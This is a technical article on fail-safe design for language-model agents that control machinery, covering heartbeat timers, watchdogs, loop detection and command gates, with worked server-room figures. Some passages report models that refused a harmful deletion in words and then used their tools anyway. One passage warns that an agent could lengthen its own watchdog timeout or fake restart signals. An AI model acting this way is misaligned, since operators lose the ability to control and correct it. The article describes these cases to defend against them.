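In the server room, detection takes up to 180 seconds, because the agent may fail immediately after sending a heartbeat. If it fails just before the next one is due, detection takes about 120 seconds. Suppose the PLC then needs 30 seconds to cancel the agent's commands and start the first chiller. Recovery is allowed six minutes: four minutes for a chiller to have an effect, 90 seconds for the staggered start of all four chillers, and a 30-second margin.

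3 + 0.5 + 6 = 9.5 minutes

24 °C + 0.5 °C per minute × 9.5 minutes = 28.75 °C

The process safety time is 16 minutes, so the room has 6.5 minutes left when the cooling takes effect. Other conditions leave less margin. If the room starts at 27 °C, it peaks at 31.75 °C, half a minute before it would reach the limit. If it starts at 24 °C but a heavier load warms it by 1 °C a minute, it peaks at 33.5 °C and the servers begin to fail. To protect the servers under that load, the timeout would have to be shorter than 90 seconds.

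The condition also limits the time between the agent's heartbeats. With the usual load, the timeout has to be shorter than 16 − 0.5 − 6 = 9.5 minutes. Google's 2018 cooling system took new readings every five minutes. If the server room's agent ran its loop that slowly and sent one heartbeat per cycle, two missed heartbeats would take ten minutes, so the PLC would have to act on a single miss. To tolerate a missed heartbeat, the loop has to run more often than the cooling decisions require, and most cycles will end with no change.

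### How often a healthy agent trips the timer

Networks lose messages, so a short timeout causes spurious trips. Let n be the number of heartbeats in a year, p the chance of losing each one, and k the number of consecutive misses that triggers the fallback. A trip needs one heartbeat that arrives and then k that do not, so if the losses are independent:

trips per year = n × (1 − p) × pᵏ

At one heartbeat a minute, there are 525,600 heartbeats in a year (n). If the network loses 1% of them, two misses in a row happen about 52 times a year, and three in a row happen about once every two years. Waiting for a third miss instead of acting on the second cuts false alarms by a factor of 100, but adds a minute to the detection time and half a degree to the peak temperature.

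With the 180-second timeout in this example, the PLC can trip after two missed heartbeats instead of three. After two misses, the agent sends the next heartbeat exactly 180 seconds after the last one that arrived. If that heartbeat takes a fifth of a second to travel, the countdown reaches zero before it arrives. Setting the timer to 185 seconds fixes this and adds only 0.04 °C to the peak temperature.

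The larger problem is that losses are rarely independent. A router restarts, a link becomes congested or someone unplugs a cable, and every heartbeat is lost until the fault clears. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats on average, but each loss makes the next one 50% likely. Half of the lost heartbeats then begin a burst, half of those bursts reach a second miss, and half of those reach a third:

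525,600 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 657 trips a year

That is nearly two trips a day, on a network with the same average loss rate as the one that tripped every two years. Before choosing a timeout, an engineer should record how long the gaps last over several weeks, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length. Sending heartbeats more often does not help much. Nine heartbeats in three minutes would make independent losses harmless, but a router that takes four minutes to restart would lose all nine. A longer timeout or a second network path would prevent that trip.

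### Commands that expire

The 9.5-minute calculation assumes that the agent fails as soon as it has switched the chillers off. Suppose instead that it plans a ten-minute stop, keeps sending heartbeats, and crashes at minute nine, when the room is already at 28.5 °C. The PLC needs another 9.5 minutes to detect the crash and restore cooling, so the room peaks at 33.25 °C and the servers overheat even though the heartbeat worked as designed. In this example, the heartbeat alone prevents overheating only if the agent fails within 6.5 minutes of stopping the chillers.

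An expiring command closes this gap. The agent sends "chillers off for five minutes" instead of "chillers off", and the PLC restarts them after five minutes unless the agent has renewed the command. Even if the agent crashes at the worst moment, cooling returns after 5 + 0.5 + 6 = 11.5 minutes, and the temperature peaks at 29.75 °C. If the agent crashes in the first two minutes, the heartbeat timer acts sooner.

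Renewals need a limit, or the agent could keep the chillers off in five-minute steps until the room overheated. Each new permission can add up to 0.5 °C/min × 11.5 min = 5.75 °C, so the PLC should grant one only while the room is below 32 − 5.75 = 26.25 °C. A five-minute stop that starts at 24 °C ends at 26.5 °C, so the PLC would not extend it. Each renewal should also come from a new decision by the agent, because a background program that renews every command automatically could keep doing so after the agent has gone silent.

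Expiry times suit commands that are safe for a short time but become dangerous if left in force. A setpoint of 24 °C doesn't need one, because it is harmless for as long as it stands and letting it lapse would only cause needless switching.

### The MQTT "last will"

Agents and equipment often communicate through a broker, a server that receives messages and passes them to whoever has subscribed. MQTT is a widely used protocol for this. For example, *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory run by language-model agents connected through MQTT.

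MQTT can alert the equipment when the agent disappears. When the agent connects, it can leave a message, called a will, with the broker, such as "agent offline". If the connection later fails, the broker sends that message to the PLC. Under version 5.0 of the OASIS standard, the agent declares a keep-alive interval and must send something at least that often. If the broker receives nothing for one and a half times the interval, it must close the connection.

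With an interval of 60 seconds, the broker acts after 90 seconds, which is half the PLC's timeout, and the early warning would lower the peak temperature by 0.75 °C. But a typical interval is a few minutes, according to the standard. With an interval of five minutes, the broker waits 7.5 minutes, and the whole response takes 14 of the available 16 minutes. The longest interval allowed is more than 18 hours, and an interval of zero turns the check off.

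The agent can also ask the broker to wait before publishing the will, and the broker cancels the message if the agent reconnects in time. This avoids false alarms from short interruptions, but the delay adds to the detection time.

A will message cannot replace the PLC's own timer. If the broker fails, the MQTT standard allows it to delay the message until it restarts, and if the PLC's connection to the broker is broken, the message cannot reach the PLC. The broker also deletes the will message when the agent disconnects normally, so it sends no message when an agent shuts down for a software update unless the agent's programmer has requested one.

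MQTT has the same background-process problem, because MQTT software commonly sends its own small "ping" messages when the application is sending nothing. These pings keep the connection open after the decision loop has stopped. OPC Foundation's *7.3.4 MQTT*, part of a widely used industrial communication standard, recommends setting the keep-alive slightly above the interval at which the application's data writers send messages, so that the connection drops when the writers stop.

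### Timers in spacecraft, trains, factories and drones

Engineers had solved much of this problem before AI agents arrived. A spacecraft's command-loss timer, for instance, restarts every time the craft receives a command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a failure of the craft's receiver and tries to restore contact, since nobody can go and repair it.

| Design | What restarts the timer | Usual wait | What happens at zero |
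|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft command-loss timer | A command from Earth | Days or weeks | The craft switches to spare radio equipment, enters a protective mode, or both |
| European Train Control System: a radio centre sends trains permission to run up to a given point | A valid new message from the radio centre | Seconds to minutes, chosen by the railway | The train brakes, or continues to the end of its permission, as the railway has chosen |
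| PROFIsafe: safety messages between a controller and devices such as motor drives | A message with a correct checksum and the expected number | Usually well under a second | The device sets its outputs to preset safe values, and an operator has to acknowledge the fault before restart |
| Drone autopilot | A heartbeat from the ground station | Seconds | The drone flies back, lands or continues its route, as the pilot has chosen |

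The waiting times differ by a factor of more than a million because the process safety times do. A probe coasting between planets can go a week without commands, while a motor can crush a hand in a fraction of a second.

The train system limits each permission by distance, which works like an expiry time. A train that loses radio contact may be allowed to keep moving because its permission ends at a known place, where it has to stop with or without a signal. A similar rule for the server room would let the agent warm the room by at most one degree per permission, however long that took.

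The spacecraft's assumption about its receiver is also useful for equipment on the ground. After the first missed heartbeat, the PLC could try a second network port while two minutes of its timeout remain. If the agent answers there, the PLC avoids a spurious trip and can report a broken cable.

### Slow models

A language model's slow answers tend to come in bursts, because a server that is busy now will probably still be busy a minute later. One afternoon of heavy demand on the model provider's servers could therefore cause many of the spurious trips calculated above.

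The decision loop should give each request to the model a deadline, such as 40 seconds. If no answer arrives in time, the loop abandons the request, leaves the present settings alone and ends the cycle. If it also withholds the heartbeat, three slow answers in a row trigger the fallback, but if it sends the heartbeat as usual, the agent may appear healthy for hours without making a decision. One solution is to include the number of the last completed decision in the heartbeat and have the PLC separately require a new decision at least every, for instance, ten minutes.

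A limit on attempts is less reliable than a limit on time. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, the agent proposes an action, tests it in a simulation and tries again if the action fails. When the agent runs out of attempts, control passes to a cautious fallback policy or a person. Five attempts could take one minute on a fast server or ten on a slow one, so such a system also needs a time limit.

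Running the model locally avoids delays caused by the internet and the provider's other customers. Köhle and colleagues ran theirs locally in a simulated factory because cloud delays would have distorted their measurements, but other kinds of delay remained. In one test, every part in an assembly station's magazines was defective, and the coordinating agent was supposed to switch to another station. In most runs, it instead kept sending work back and forth between assembly and inspection, for an average of 1,050 seconds (17.5 minutes) before a timeout ended the run. That average is longer than the server room's process safety time.

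*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete arrangement for a Chinese solar telescope that uses a language model to make observing decisions. A monitor regularly probes the remote model. After three failed probes in a row, each with a five-second timeout, the system stops using the remote model within 60 seconds. The programs that analyse clouds and image quality then return plain data summaries in under a tenth of a second. The design passes decisions to a smaller model at the station, although the team had not yet measured that model's performance there. If the local model fails too, the telescope's original rule-based scheduler takes over, and manual observation is the last resort.

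The system switches back to the remote model after one successful call. This is reasonable for a telescope, where the main harm from a wrong switch is probably lost observing time. In a server room, an unstable connection could make control alternate between the agent and the thermostat all day, which the latch is meant to prevent. A successful probe also shows only that the model's server is responding, not that the agent's own loop is working.

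### Commands that arrive after the connection returns

When a link recovers, old commands may still arrive. Suppose the PLC loses its connection to the broker for ten minutes while the agent keeps sending commands. Depending on its settings, the broker may store them and deliver them all at once when the PLC reconnects. The chillers would then receive an "off" that made sense eight minutes ago and, within a second, an "on" from three minutes ago.

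Two MQTT settings can keep the broker from delivering old commands when the PLC reconnects. The PLC can ask the broker to start a new session at each connection and store no messages while the PLC is disconnected. *supported mqtt versions*, a guide from the broker supplier Cedalo, explains that the sender can also give each message a lifetime, after which the broker no longer delivers it. Neither setting helps with a message that the PLC has already received and queued, so the PLC should check a command's age and sequence number immediately before carrying it out.

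The AWS outage began because a program relied on an out-of-date check. AWS uses automatic programs to update the address records that other computers use to find its database service, DynamoDB. Each program checked only once, at the start, that its plan for the records was newer than the one in force. On 19 October 2025, one program was unusually delayed. By the time it reached the database's main address, a second program had installed a newer plan there, and the slow program overwrote it with its old one. The second program then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

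Resetting the latch after a fallback raises the same issue, because the agent may have sent dozens of commands while the thermostat was in control. The PLC can give the agent a new session number at each reset and reject every command that carries an earlier number.

### When many sites lose the same provider

The AWS outage lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 pm the next day, with different services affected at different times. Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers, which customers control through an app, depended on AWS. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some stayed at full heat and others were stuck in a sitting position. One woman had to unplug hers. According to MacTrast's *aws outage caused 2000 smart beds to overheat* (2025), the beds stayed at their last active setting.

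These reports come from customers and do not show how many beds were affected, but they illustrate the danger of holding the last value. A high setting that is pleasant for 20 minutes at bedtime may be unbearable for a whole night. An expiring command would have returned the bed to a neutral temperature without the cloud. Engadget's *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs* reports that the company later added an "outage mode" that keeps the beds working when the cloud is unavailable, but that a software fault in some older control units has since disabled beds again. Local control removes the dependence on the provider but does not protect against faults in the local software.

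Scheduled commands can depend on the cloud as much as live ones do. When Google's smart-home products failed for users on several continents in August 2026, some users' preset automations did not run, according to International Business Times' *Google Nest and Home Devices Down*. The reports pointed to Google's servers, though Google had not confirmed a cause. If an agent's plan includes restarting the chillers in ten minutes, the PLC should hold that instruction from the beginning.

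Lost contact with a cloud platform is also the suspected cause of the robotaxi stop in Wuhan. Customer service told a passenger who pressed the emergency button that there was a "network fault", according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That report, published in September, added that Baidu had still not published the cause. The size of the fleet complicates this explanation. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, while the Los Angeles Times reported hundreds. Police counted just over 100 stopped cars. Either most of the fleet was off the road that evening, or the fault cut off only some of the cars.

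The return of a provider can be as difficult as its loss. AWS manages its physical servers with leases, permissions that expire unless a management program renews them every few minutes. The renewals needed the database, so leases expired across the region during the outage. Customers' running machines were unaffected, because an expired lease only prevented changes such as starting a new machine. When the database recovered at 2:25 am, the management program tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no prepared procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted the management computers in stages. The last leases were in place at 5:28 am, three hours after the database recovered.

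Sites that share an agent provider could have the same problem. Suppose 3,000 buildings try to reconnect at once, the provider can handle ten requests a second, and each request times out after 180 seconds. The provider answers the first 1,800. The other 1,200 time out and are sent again while the provider's servers are still processing the abandoned originals. If each building instead waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before its first attempt, the provider receives about five requests a second and can answer them all. The buildings can wait because their thermostats are already running the cooling.

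## How does a watchdog catch an agent that is running but stuck?

An agent can send a valid heartbeat every minute while it repeats the same useless query or works from an hour-old temperature reading. To catch this, the equipment needs a watchdog that checks more than whether messages arrive regularly. Most methods for doing so come from the watchdogs in small control computers.

### The basic timer

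A watchdog timer is a countdown, often on a separate chip, that the control program has to keep restarting. Suppose a PLC's program takes 10 milliseconds per cycle and restarts a 50-millisecond countdown at the end of each one. If a programming error traps the program in an endless loop, it never reaches the instruction that restarts the countdown, and the countdown runs out. The watchdog chip then sends a signal to the processor's reset pin, which restarts the program. Meanwhile, a second output from the watchdog can force the machine's actuators into preset positions.

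The electrician should wire each chiller in the server room to run on its own built-in controls whenever the PLC's signal disappears, because "off" would be the wrong preset there.

If the instruction that restarts the watchdog's countdown is inside the loop where the program is stuck, the countdown keeps restarting and the watchdog never detects the fault.

### Stronger watchdogs

A processor steps through its program at the pace of an electronic clock. If the watchdog counts the same clock's ticks and the clock stops, the countdown also stops and the watchdog never triggers. A watchdog with a separate clock keeps counting. It can also detect when the processor's clock has slowed enough that a cycle takes longer than 50 milliseconds.

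A time window adds a lower limit to the time between restarts of the watchdog's timer. If the program must restart the timer between 8 and 12 milliseconds after the previous restart, the watchdog also trips when the program skips half its work and finishes in 4 milliseconds.

A program can take the right amount of time and still run its steps in the wrong order, or repeat one and skip another. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes a sequence check for this. Each routine adds its own marker to a list, and the program restarts the watchdog only if the list is complete and in order. AUTOSAR, a partnership that publishes software standards for cars, points out in its *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR* that a single marker at the start of a routine shows only that the routine started again, not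 which path it took. More markers catch more errors but take longer to configure.

The most demanding type of watchdog sends the processor a question and checks its answer. One Analog Devices chip uses an eight-digit binary number, such as 10110010, as the question. The processor adds the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth digits from the right, which gives 3. It then drops the leftmost digit and appends a 1 if the sum is odd or a 0 if it is even, so the correct answer is 01100101. That answer becomes the next question, and the sequence runs through all 255 non-zero numbers before repeating. A damaged program might still send a pulse at the right moment, but it is unlikely to keep calculating correct answers.

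### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous hardware failures that an automatic test detects. The final draft of IEC 61508-2, part of the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits the coverage a designer may claim for each type of watchdog (IEC, 1999).

| Watchdog | Highest rating | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clock, no time window | Low | 60% |
| Separate clock and time window | Medium | 90% |
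| Sequence check alone | Medium | 90% |
| Timing check that includes an online test of the timing monitor | Medium | 90% |
| Timing and sequence checks combined | High | 99% |

If a processor's program sequence failed dangerously once every 100 years (an invented figure), a watchdog that catches 60% of these failures would miss one every 250 years on average. A watchdog that catches 90% would miss one every 1,000 years, and one that catches 99% would miss one every 10,000 years.

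These ratings are maximums, and a poor design can achieve much less. Analog Devices gives the same ratings for the three types it lists and notes that designs outside the standard must be validated by deliberately inserting faults. There is no row for the question-and-answer watchdog. Analog Devices claims that this type catches more faults than timing and sequence checks do, but the company sells the chip and so has an interest in the claim.

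The same draft highly recommends program sequence monitoring at all four of the standard's safety integrity levels, so a designer who omits it must justify doing so. But the coverage percentages apply only to hardware failures. A language model that repeats itself is usually running on working hardware, so adding a time window doesn't justify a claim of 90% coverage for the agent's mistakes.

### Three levels in an engine controller

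An electronic accelerator pedal has no cable to the engine, so a software fault could make the car accelerate by itself. A working group of the German car industry association, VDA, developed a monitoring scheme called E-Gas to guard against this. Texas Instruments (2022), which makes chips that support the scheme, considers it suitable for other applications too, if it fits their timing and environment.

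The first level runs the engine, for example by calculating how far to open the throttle. The second checks the first, typically with a simpler calculation of how much torque the pedal position justifies. The third checks the hardware that runs the other two, according to dSPACE, a supplier of test computers for car electronics. *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units* (Bauer, 2003), a Bosch patent, describes a third level that monitors the programs of the second. One control unit sends a question to another and compares the reply with the expected answer.

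For the server room, the agent would be the first level and the command gate the second. The watchdog should supervise both, because a crashed gate is at least as dangerous as a crashed agent. The watchdog should also act without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's summary of the scheme's guidelines, lists a similar rule, that monitoring should depend as little as possible on the driver's reaction.

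### Why agents loop

A PLC's program normally runs the same steps in every cycle. An agent's program sends a prompt to the model, runs any tool the model calls (a tool is a function such as "read temperature"), adds the result to the prompt and sends it again. The cycle ends when the model stops calling tools, so unless the programmer sets a limit, the model's output determines how long the cycle lasts.

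*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. Its analysis program flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, the loop continued as long as the model asked for web searches, and each search made the next prompt longer. The count is a minimum because the analysis excluded agents that get stuck for reasons not visible in the code.

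Common agent frameworks offer limits, but Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave them out, set them badly or place them outside the loop. Suppose an agent is limited to 20 tool calls per attempt and each call takes five seconds. Each attempt ends within 100 seconds, but the agent can still run all night if another program retries every failed attempt.

A limit on steps is also slow to react. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that kept trying to read a file that did not exist. Its developers added a test that turns the tool name and arguments of each call into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of the last 20 calls. The test catches a loop within three repetitions. It can also catch an agent that alternates between two calls, which a test for consecutive repeats would miss. But any change in the arguments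 changes the hash, so the test misses an agent that requests 24.0 °C, then 24.1 °C, then 24.2 °C.

Detecting a loop does not guarantee that the agent will stop looping or complete its task. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses genetic data in 16 steps. When the agent repeated a call, the surrounding program prompted the model to stop and summarise its work. This happened 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases, but only eight of those 12 steps succeeded. The other two loops continued until they reached the limit of 200 calls.

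### Operational hallucination and safety drift

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes two ways agents fail. "Operational hallucination" is when an agent keeps taking actions that fit its own reasoning but not the real state of the task, such as recalculating a result it already has. "Safety drift" is when an agent first refuses a harmful request and then starts carrying it out.

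The experiment tested seven models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each could read files, write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. Two of the four tasks were dilemmas: changing a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child, and inflating a company's profit to save jobs. The third was to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a harmless calculation of average profit. In one version of the experiment, the models planned briefly and began work, while in the other they first had to reflect on the ethics of the request.

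The researchers counted three or more identical tool calls in a row as a livelock, meaning that the agent is active but makes no progress. In the direct version, their published fractions work out at nine livelocks in 28 runs:

| Task | Runs with a livelock |
|---|---|
| Two dilemmas | 5 of 14 |
| Deleting the record | 3 of 7 |
| Harmless calculation | 1 of 7 |

GPT-4o accounted for three of the nine, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B had none. In the harmless task, the one looping agent found the correct average early, then kept rereading the file and recalculating the average until it ran out of turns.

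When asked to delete the record, four of the seven models refused in words but then used their tools anyway. The paper describes one run in which the agent read the patient database several times and then tried to run code that would have removed the record. But the scoring counted any tool call in this task as a violation, so some of the four may not have attempted the deletion.

This pilot study ran each model once on each task in each version, and newer models may behave differently. It shows that both failures occur without an attacker, but the sample is far too small to predict how often an agent in a plant would fail.

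Yu and colleagues propose a supervision layer that compares each tool call with the agent's earlier refusals, keeps a reliable record of results and can force the agent to stop. When they tested the comparison on the recorded safety-drift runs, it flagged every run before the agent changed anything. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the comparison reused detection logic from the program that scored the runs. They did not test the layer's loop detector or run the layer with a live agent.

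### Progress checks for the server room

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends catching a stuck agent by limiting its steps, checking for repeated calls, and checking whether its state has changed. The last two tests need adapting for machinery. An agent that controls a room should read the same thermometer every minute, so repeated reads across decisions are normal. A room that stays at 24 °C all night is a success even though nothing has changed. A better sign of progress is a completed decision based on a recent reading.

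| Check | Example limit | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Step budget | 20 tool calls per decision | The agent keeps requesting weather forecasts and never decides |
| Repeated commands | The same command three times within one decision | The agent keeps trying to start a chiller that is under repair |
| Fresh reading | Each decision must rest on a reading less than two minutes old | The agent works from a stored temperature |
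| Minimum time | No decision in under one second | An error makes the program skip the model and resend its last answer |
| Decision deadline | A new decision at least every eight minutes | The agent stalls for any reason |

The first two checks belong in the program around the model, because the PLC does not receive every tool call. The other three can run in the PLC.

The fresh-reading check can use the counter that the PLC sends with its readings. The agent's program has to keep each counter number attached to its temperature when it builds the prompt, then return that number with the decision. If the program just copied the latest number into the reply, the model could still be using an old temperature. A failed thermometer needs a separate test, since its reading may stay the same while the counter number changes every minute.

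The decision deadline, plus the time needed for switching and recovery, must fit within the process safety time. If the agent stalls after sending "chillers off", the room reaches 32 °C in 16 minutes. Switching and recovery take 6.5 minutes, so a ten-minute deadline would restore cooling after 16.5 minutes, which is too late. With an eight-minute deadline, cooling returns after 14.5 minutes and the room peaks at 31.25 °C. The deadline can be longer if the "chillers off" command expires by itself.

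The PLC should start the countdown for each decision when the previous one arrives. AUTOSAR's deadline monitor, by contrast, checks the time between two points in a program only when the program reaches the second, so it detects a step that finishes late but misses one that never finishes.

The PLC could also test the agent once an hour by sending it an invented reading, such as 31 °C with every chiller off, and checking that it decides to start the chillers. The PLC must not carry out that decision, and the invented reading must not stay in the agent's memory. A correct response shows that the whole loop works, but gives little assurance about harder decisions.

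### Safe state first, then restart

When the watchdog trips, the PLC should give the thermostat control of the cooling before any attempt to repair the agent, because a restart can take minutes or fail, and the room may be warming meanwhile. Switching to the thermostat first also leaves time to save the agent's recent prompts and tool calls. A restart could erase these, and they may be the only evidence of why the agent got stuck.

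The restart should affect as little as possible. AUTOSAR's responses range from handling the error inside the faulty component, through shutting down its section of the software, to resetting the whole processor. On the agent's server, a supervising program could first end the current decision, then restart the agent, and restart the whole server only if that fails. The agent should begin with an empty conversation and new readings, because reloading the old conversation may put it back into the loop.

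Repeated restarts quickly stop being useful. If each restart has an 80% chance of clearing a temporary fault, all three of the first three restarts will fail only 0.8% of the time. After three failures, the cause is probably permanent, such as an expired password or a document that the model repeatedly mishandles. Without a limit on restarts, an agent that takes two minutes to restart and stalls eight minutes later would restart 144 times a day.

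The restart count should be stored outside the agent so that a restart doesn't erase it. It should return to zero only after a long period of normal operation, perhaps a day. If every successful start cleared it, an agent that stalls eight minutes after each start would never reach the restart limit.

Guo and colleagues allow one complete retry from a clean state. If that fails, a separate repair agent may apply a single fix but may not alter the original data. This approach suits a data analysis that someone can run again. In a plant, the repair agent would be another language model with permission to change things, so it is safer to leave the latch set and call an engineer.

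### Who watches the watchdog?

A watchdog can fail silently, and the fault that stops a computer can also stop its watchdog. Analog Devices therefore warns against relying only on the watchdog built into many processors. A separate chip with its own clock and power supply avoids most of these shared failures. The PLC's timer is already separate from the agent, but it should also be on a different power circuit from the agent's server.

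The watchdog also needs a self-test. At start-up, the PLC can withhold the restart signal and confirm that the watchdog trips before giving the agent control. Bauer's patent describes another approach, in which control units check each other by sending questions. The last device in the chain of checks can be one simple enough to fail safely, such as a relay that keeps the agent in control only while it receives a steady signal.

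The agent must not be able to change the watchdog's settings. An agent that can run commands on its own server might lengthen a timeout that keeps interrupting its work, or write a script that sends the restart signal. It could do this without bad intent, because a model told to fix repeated interruptions may treat the timer as the fault. AUTOSAR fixes its supervision rules when engineers configure the software, and ordinary programs cannot alter its memory protection. In the server room, the limits should be part of the PLC's program, and the agent's account should be allowed to write only the setpoint and the chiller commands.

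Even a well-protected watchdog detects only activity that is missing, mistimed or in the wrong order. If the agent reads a fresh temperature, takes 20 seconds to decide and switches off every chiller because it has misread the maintenance schedule, it passes every check in the table. Guo and colleagues' program for checking output files had the same weakness. It tested whether files existed and had a plausible structure, and it caught only 39 of 87 deliberately inserted faults. When they separately compared the files with known correct results, they caught all 12 that were well formed but contained wrong numbers.

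## How are commands that break a limit kept from the machine?

An agent that passes every heartbeat and watchdog check can still request a room temperature of 35 °C. The command gate is meant to block such requests. Its rules apply to the command itself, so the result is the same whatever caused the mistake.

### The gate, step by step

A gate for the server room could work as follows. Most of its checks come from the gate that Joo and Kim placed in front of their Korean test plant, but the order differs slightly and the limits are invented.

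1. The tag must be on a permitted list. A tag is a named value in the control system, such as the room setpoint. An engineer can list the few tags that an agent needs, but would probably forget some of the hundreds it should leave alone.
2. The value must be between 20 and 28 °C. This stops gross errors, such as 240 instead of 24.0.
3. The step must be no more than 1 °C. A jump from 28 °C to 20 °C stays within the range, but could make every chiller start at once.
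4. All changes in the past hour must add up to no more than 2 °C, and the new value must be within 3 °C of the one an operator last approved.
5. At least 15 minutes must have passed since the last change, so that the agent can see what that change did before making another.
6. Nobody may have changed a setting by hand in the past 30 minutes. A person who has just intervened may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a technician is working on a pump.
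7. The equipment's own interlocks must allow the action. They might prevent a chiller from starting while its water pump is off, whoever sends the command.
8. If the command passes, the gate writes the value to the PLC and reads it back.
9. The gate records the command, the time and the outcome, including the reason for any refusal.

The right waiting time depends on how slowly the plant responds. The chamber in the Korean plant has a time constant of about three hours, so it completes 63% of a temperature change in that time. The researchers prompted their agents to continue every ten minutes. Ten minutes after a command, only about 5% of the change (1 − e^(−10/180)) has happened. An agent that sees so little effect may conclude that its command was too weak and send a stronger one.

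Rate limits and waiting times should apply only to changes that reduce safety. Suppose the agent stops the chillers and then detects that the room is warming. If the gate made it wait 15 minutes before restarting them, cooling would return after 15 + 0.5 + 6 = 21.5 minutes, and the delay would let the room reach 34.75 °C unless another safeguard prevented it. Commands that restore cooling should skip the waiting time and be checked only by the interlocks.

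### Why small steps need a cumulative limit

The agent in this example wants to save energy and raises the setpoint by one degree at a time from the operator's 24 °C.

| Time | Requested setpoint | Step | Total change in past hour | Distance from 24 °C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 25 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C | Accepted |
| 10:30 | 26 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C | Accepted |
| 11:05 | 27 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C | 3 °C | Accepted |
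| 11:40 | 28 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C | 4 °C | Refused |

The last request passes the checks on range, step size, hourly change and waiting time, and only the cumulative limit stops it. This limit matters if the agent is then lost, because the heartbeat design takes 9.5 minutes to restore cooling. A room that starts at 27 °C peaks just below the 32 °C limit, but one that starts at 28 °C would reach 32.75 °C.

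A fixed range ending at 27 °C would have stopped this drift too. The cumulative limit protects better when an operator changes the starting value. Suppose new servers make the room warm by 0.75 °C a minute, and the operator lowers the setpoint to 21 °C to compensate. With only a fixed range, the agent could raise the setpoint step by step to 27 °C, and if the agent were then lost, the room would reach about 34 °C. The cumulative limit stops the agent at 24 °C, so the room would peak at about 31 °C.

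The starting value should therefore change only when a person approves a new one. If the gate reset it every midnight, the agent could add three degrees a day until it reached the edge of the range. The hourly limit restricts repeated switching. An agent that switches between 24 °C and 25 °C stays close to the operator's value, but every movement counts toward the hourly total, so the third change within an hour fails. The gate must also keep one total per tag, not per agent, or two agents could together move the setpoint twice as far as the limit allows.

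### Refusing or trimming

When a value is out of range, the gate can refuse the command or trim the value to the nearest allowed one. Control engineers routinely trim values. For example, if a conventional controller calculates a valve opening of 110%, the valve opens to 100%, which is the closest it can get to the required opening.

Trimming is riskier with a language model because a value outside the range may mean that the whole command is wrong. Suppose a room is set to 24 °C and the agent wants to keep it there, but confuses its units and sends 75, because 24 °C is about 75 °F. A gate that trims would set the room to 28 °C, the warmest value in the range, while a gate that refuses would leave it at 24 °C. Trimming also changes what the agent asked for, so unless the gate reports the new value, the agent plans its next step from a false assumption. Some commands, such as "stop all chillers",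 can't be trimmed because they have no nearest allowed value.

Refusing a command can also cause problems, because the equipment keeps its last setting, which may be the one that needs changing. The gate should report which rule the command broke so that the agent can correct it. The gate should also count refusals, because after several in a row it is safer to give the thermostat control than to let the agent keep guessing.

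A gate should accept or refuse commands that belong together as a group. Suppose the agent sends "stop chiller 1" and "start chiller 2" while the second chiller is under repair. A gate that checks each command separately would accept the stop and refuse the start, and the room would lose cooling although neither decision was wrong by itself.

### Fourteen runs on a Korean dry-air plant

Joo and Kim tested their gate at the Korea Institute of Energy Research on a test version of the plants that supply very dry air to industrial rooms. Its dehumidifier, air handler and chiller are commercial machines controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use the plant daily.

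In eight runs, the agent had to make the air leaving a test chamber slightly less dry by raising its dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, to within 0.3 °C. In each run, the agent was allowed to change only one setpoint: the air handler's humidity, between 3% and 7%, or the temperature of the supply air, between 15 and 21 °C. The researchers told the agent the goal but not the permitted setpoint or its limits, so it had to learn them from the gate's refusals.

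A run ended when the agent declared it had finished, its time ran out, the gate blocked five commands in a row, or one of the plant's safety rules stopped the run. The researchers' program then restored the original setpoint.

Of the 61 commands that reached the gate, it refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not permitted in that run | 15 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
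| Single step too large | 1 |

Most of these commands were reasonable to try. Eleven of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint concerned the chilled water, which the plant's own operating knowledge advises adjusting together with the supply air. Three more concerned the rotor that dries the air, and one concerned a fan. In one run, the agent tried to adjust the rotor and was refused. Ten seconds later it raised the humidity setpoint, which it was allowed to change, from 5% to 6%, and this worked.

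The cumulative refusals probably occurred because the limit let agents bring the chamber into the temperature band but often not to its middle. Each degree of supply-air temperature warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so a rise of 0.6 °C needs three to four degrees, and the gate allowed a cumulative change of three. One agent kept asking for more after it had used up the allowance, and its run ended after five consecutive refusals.

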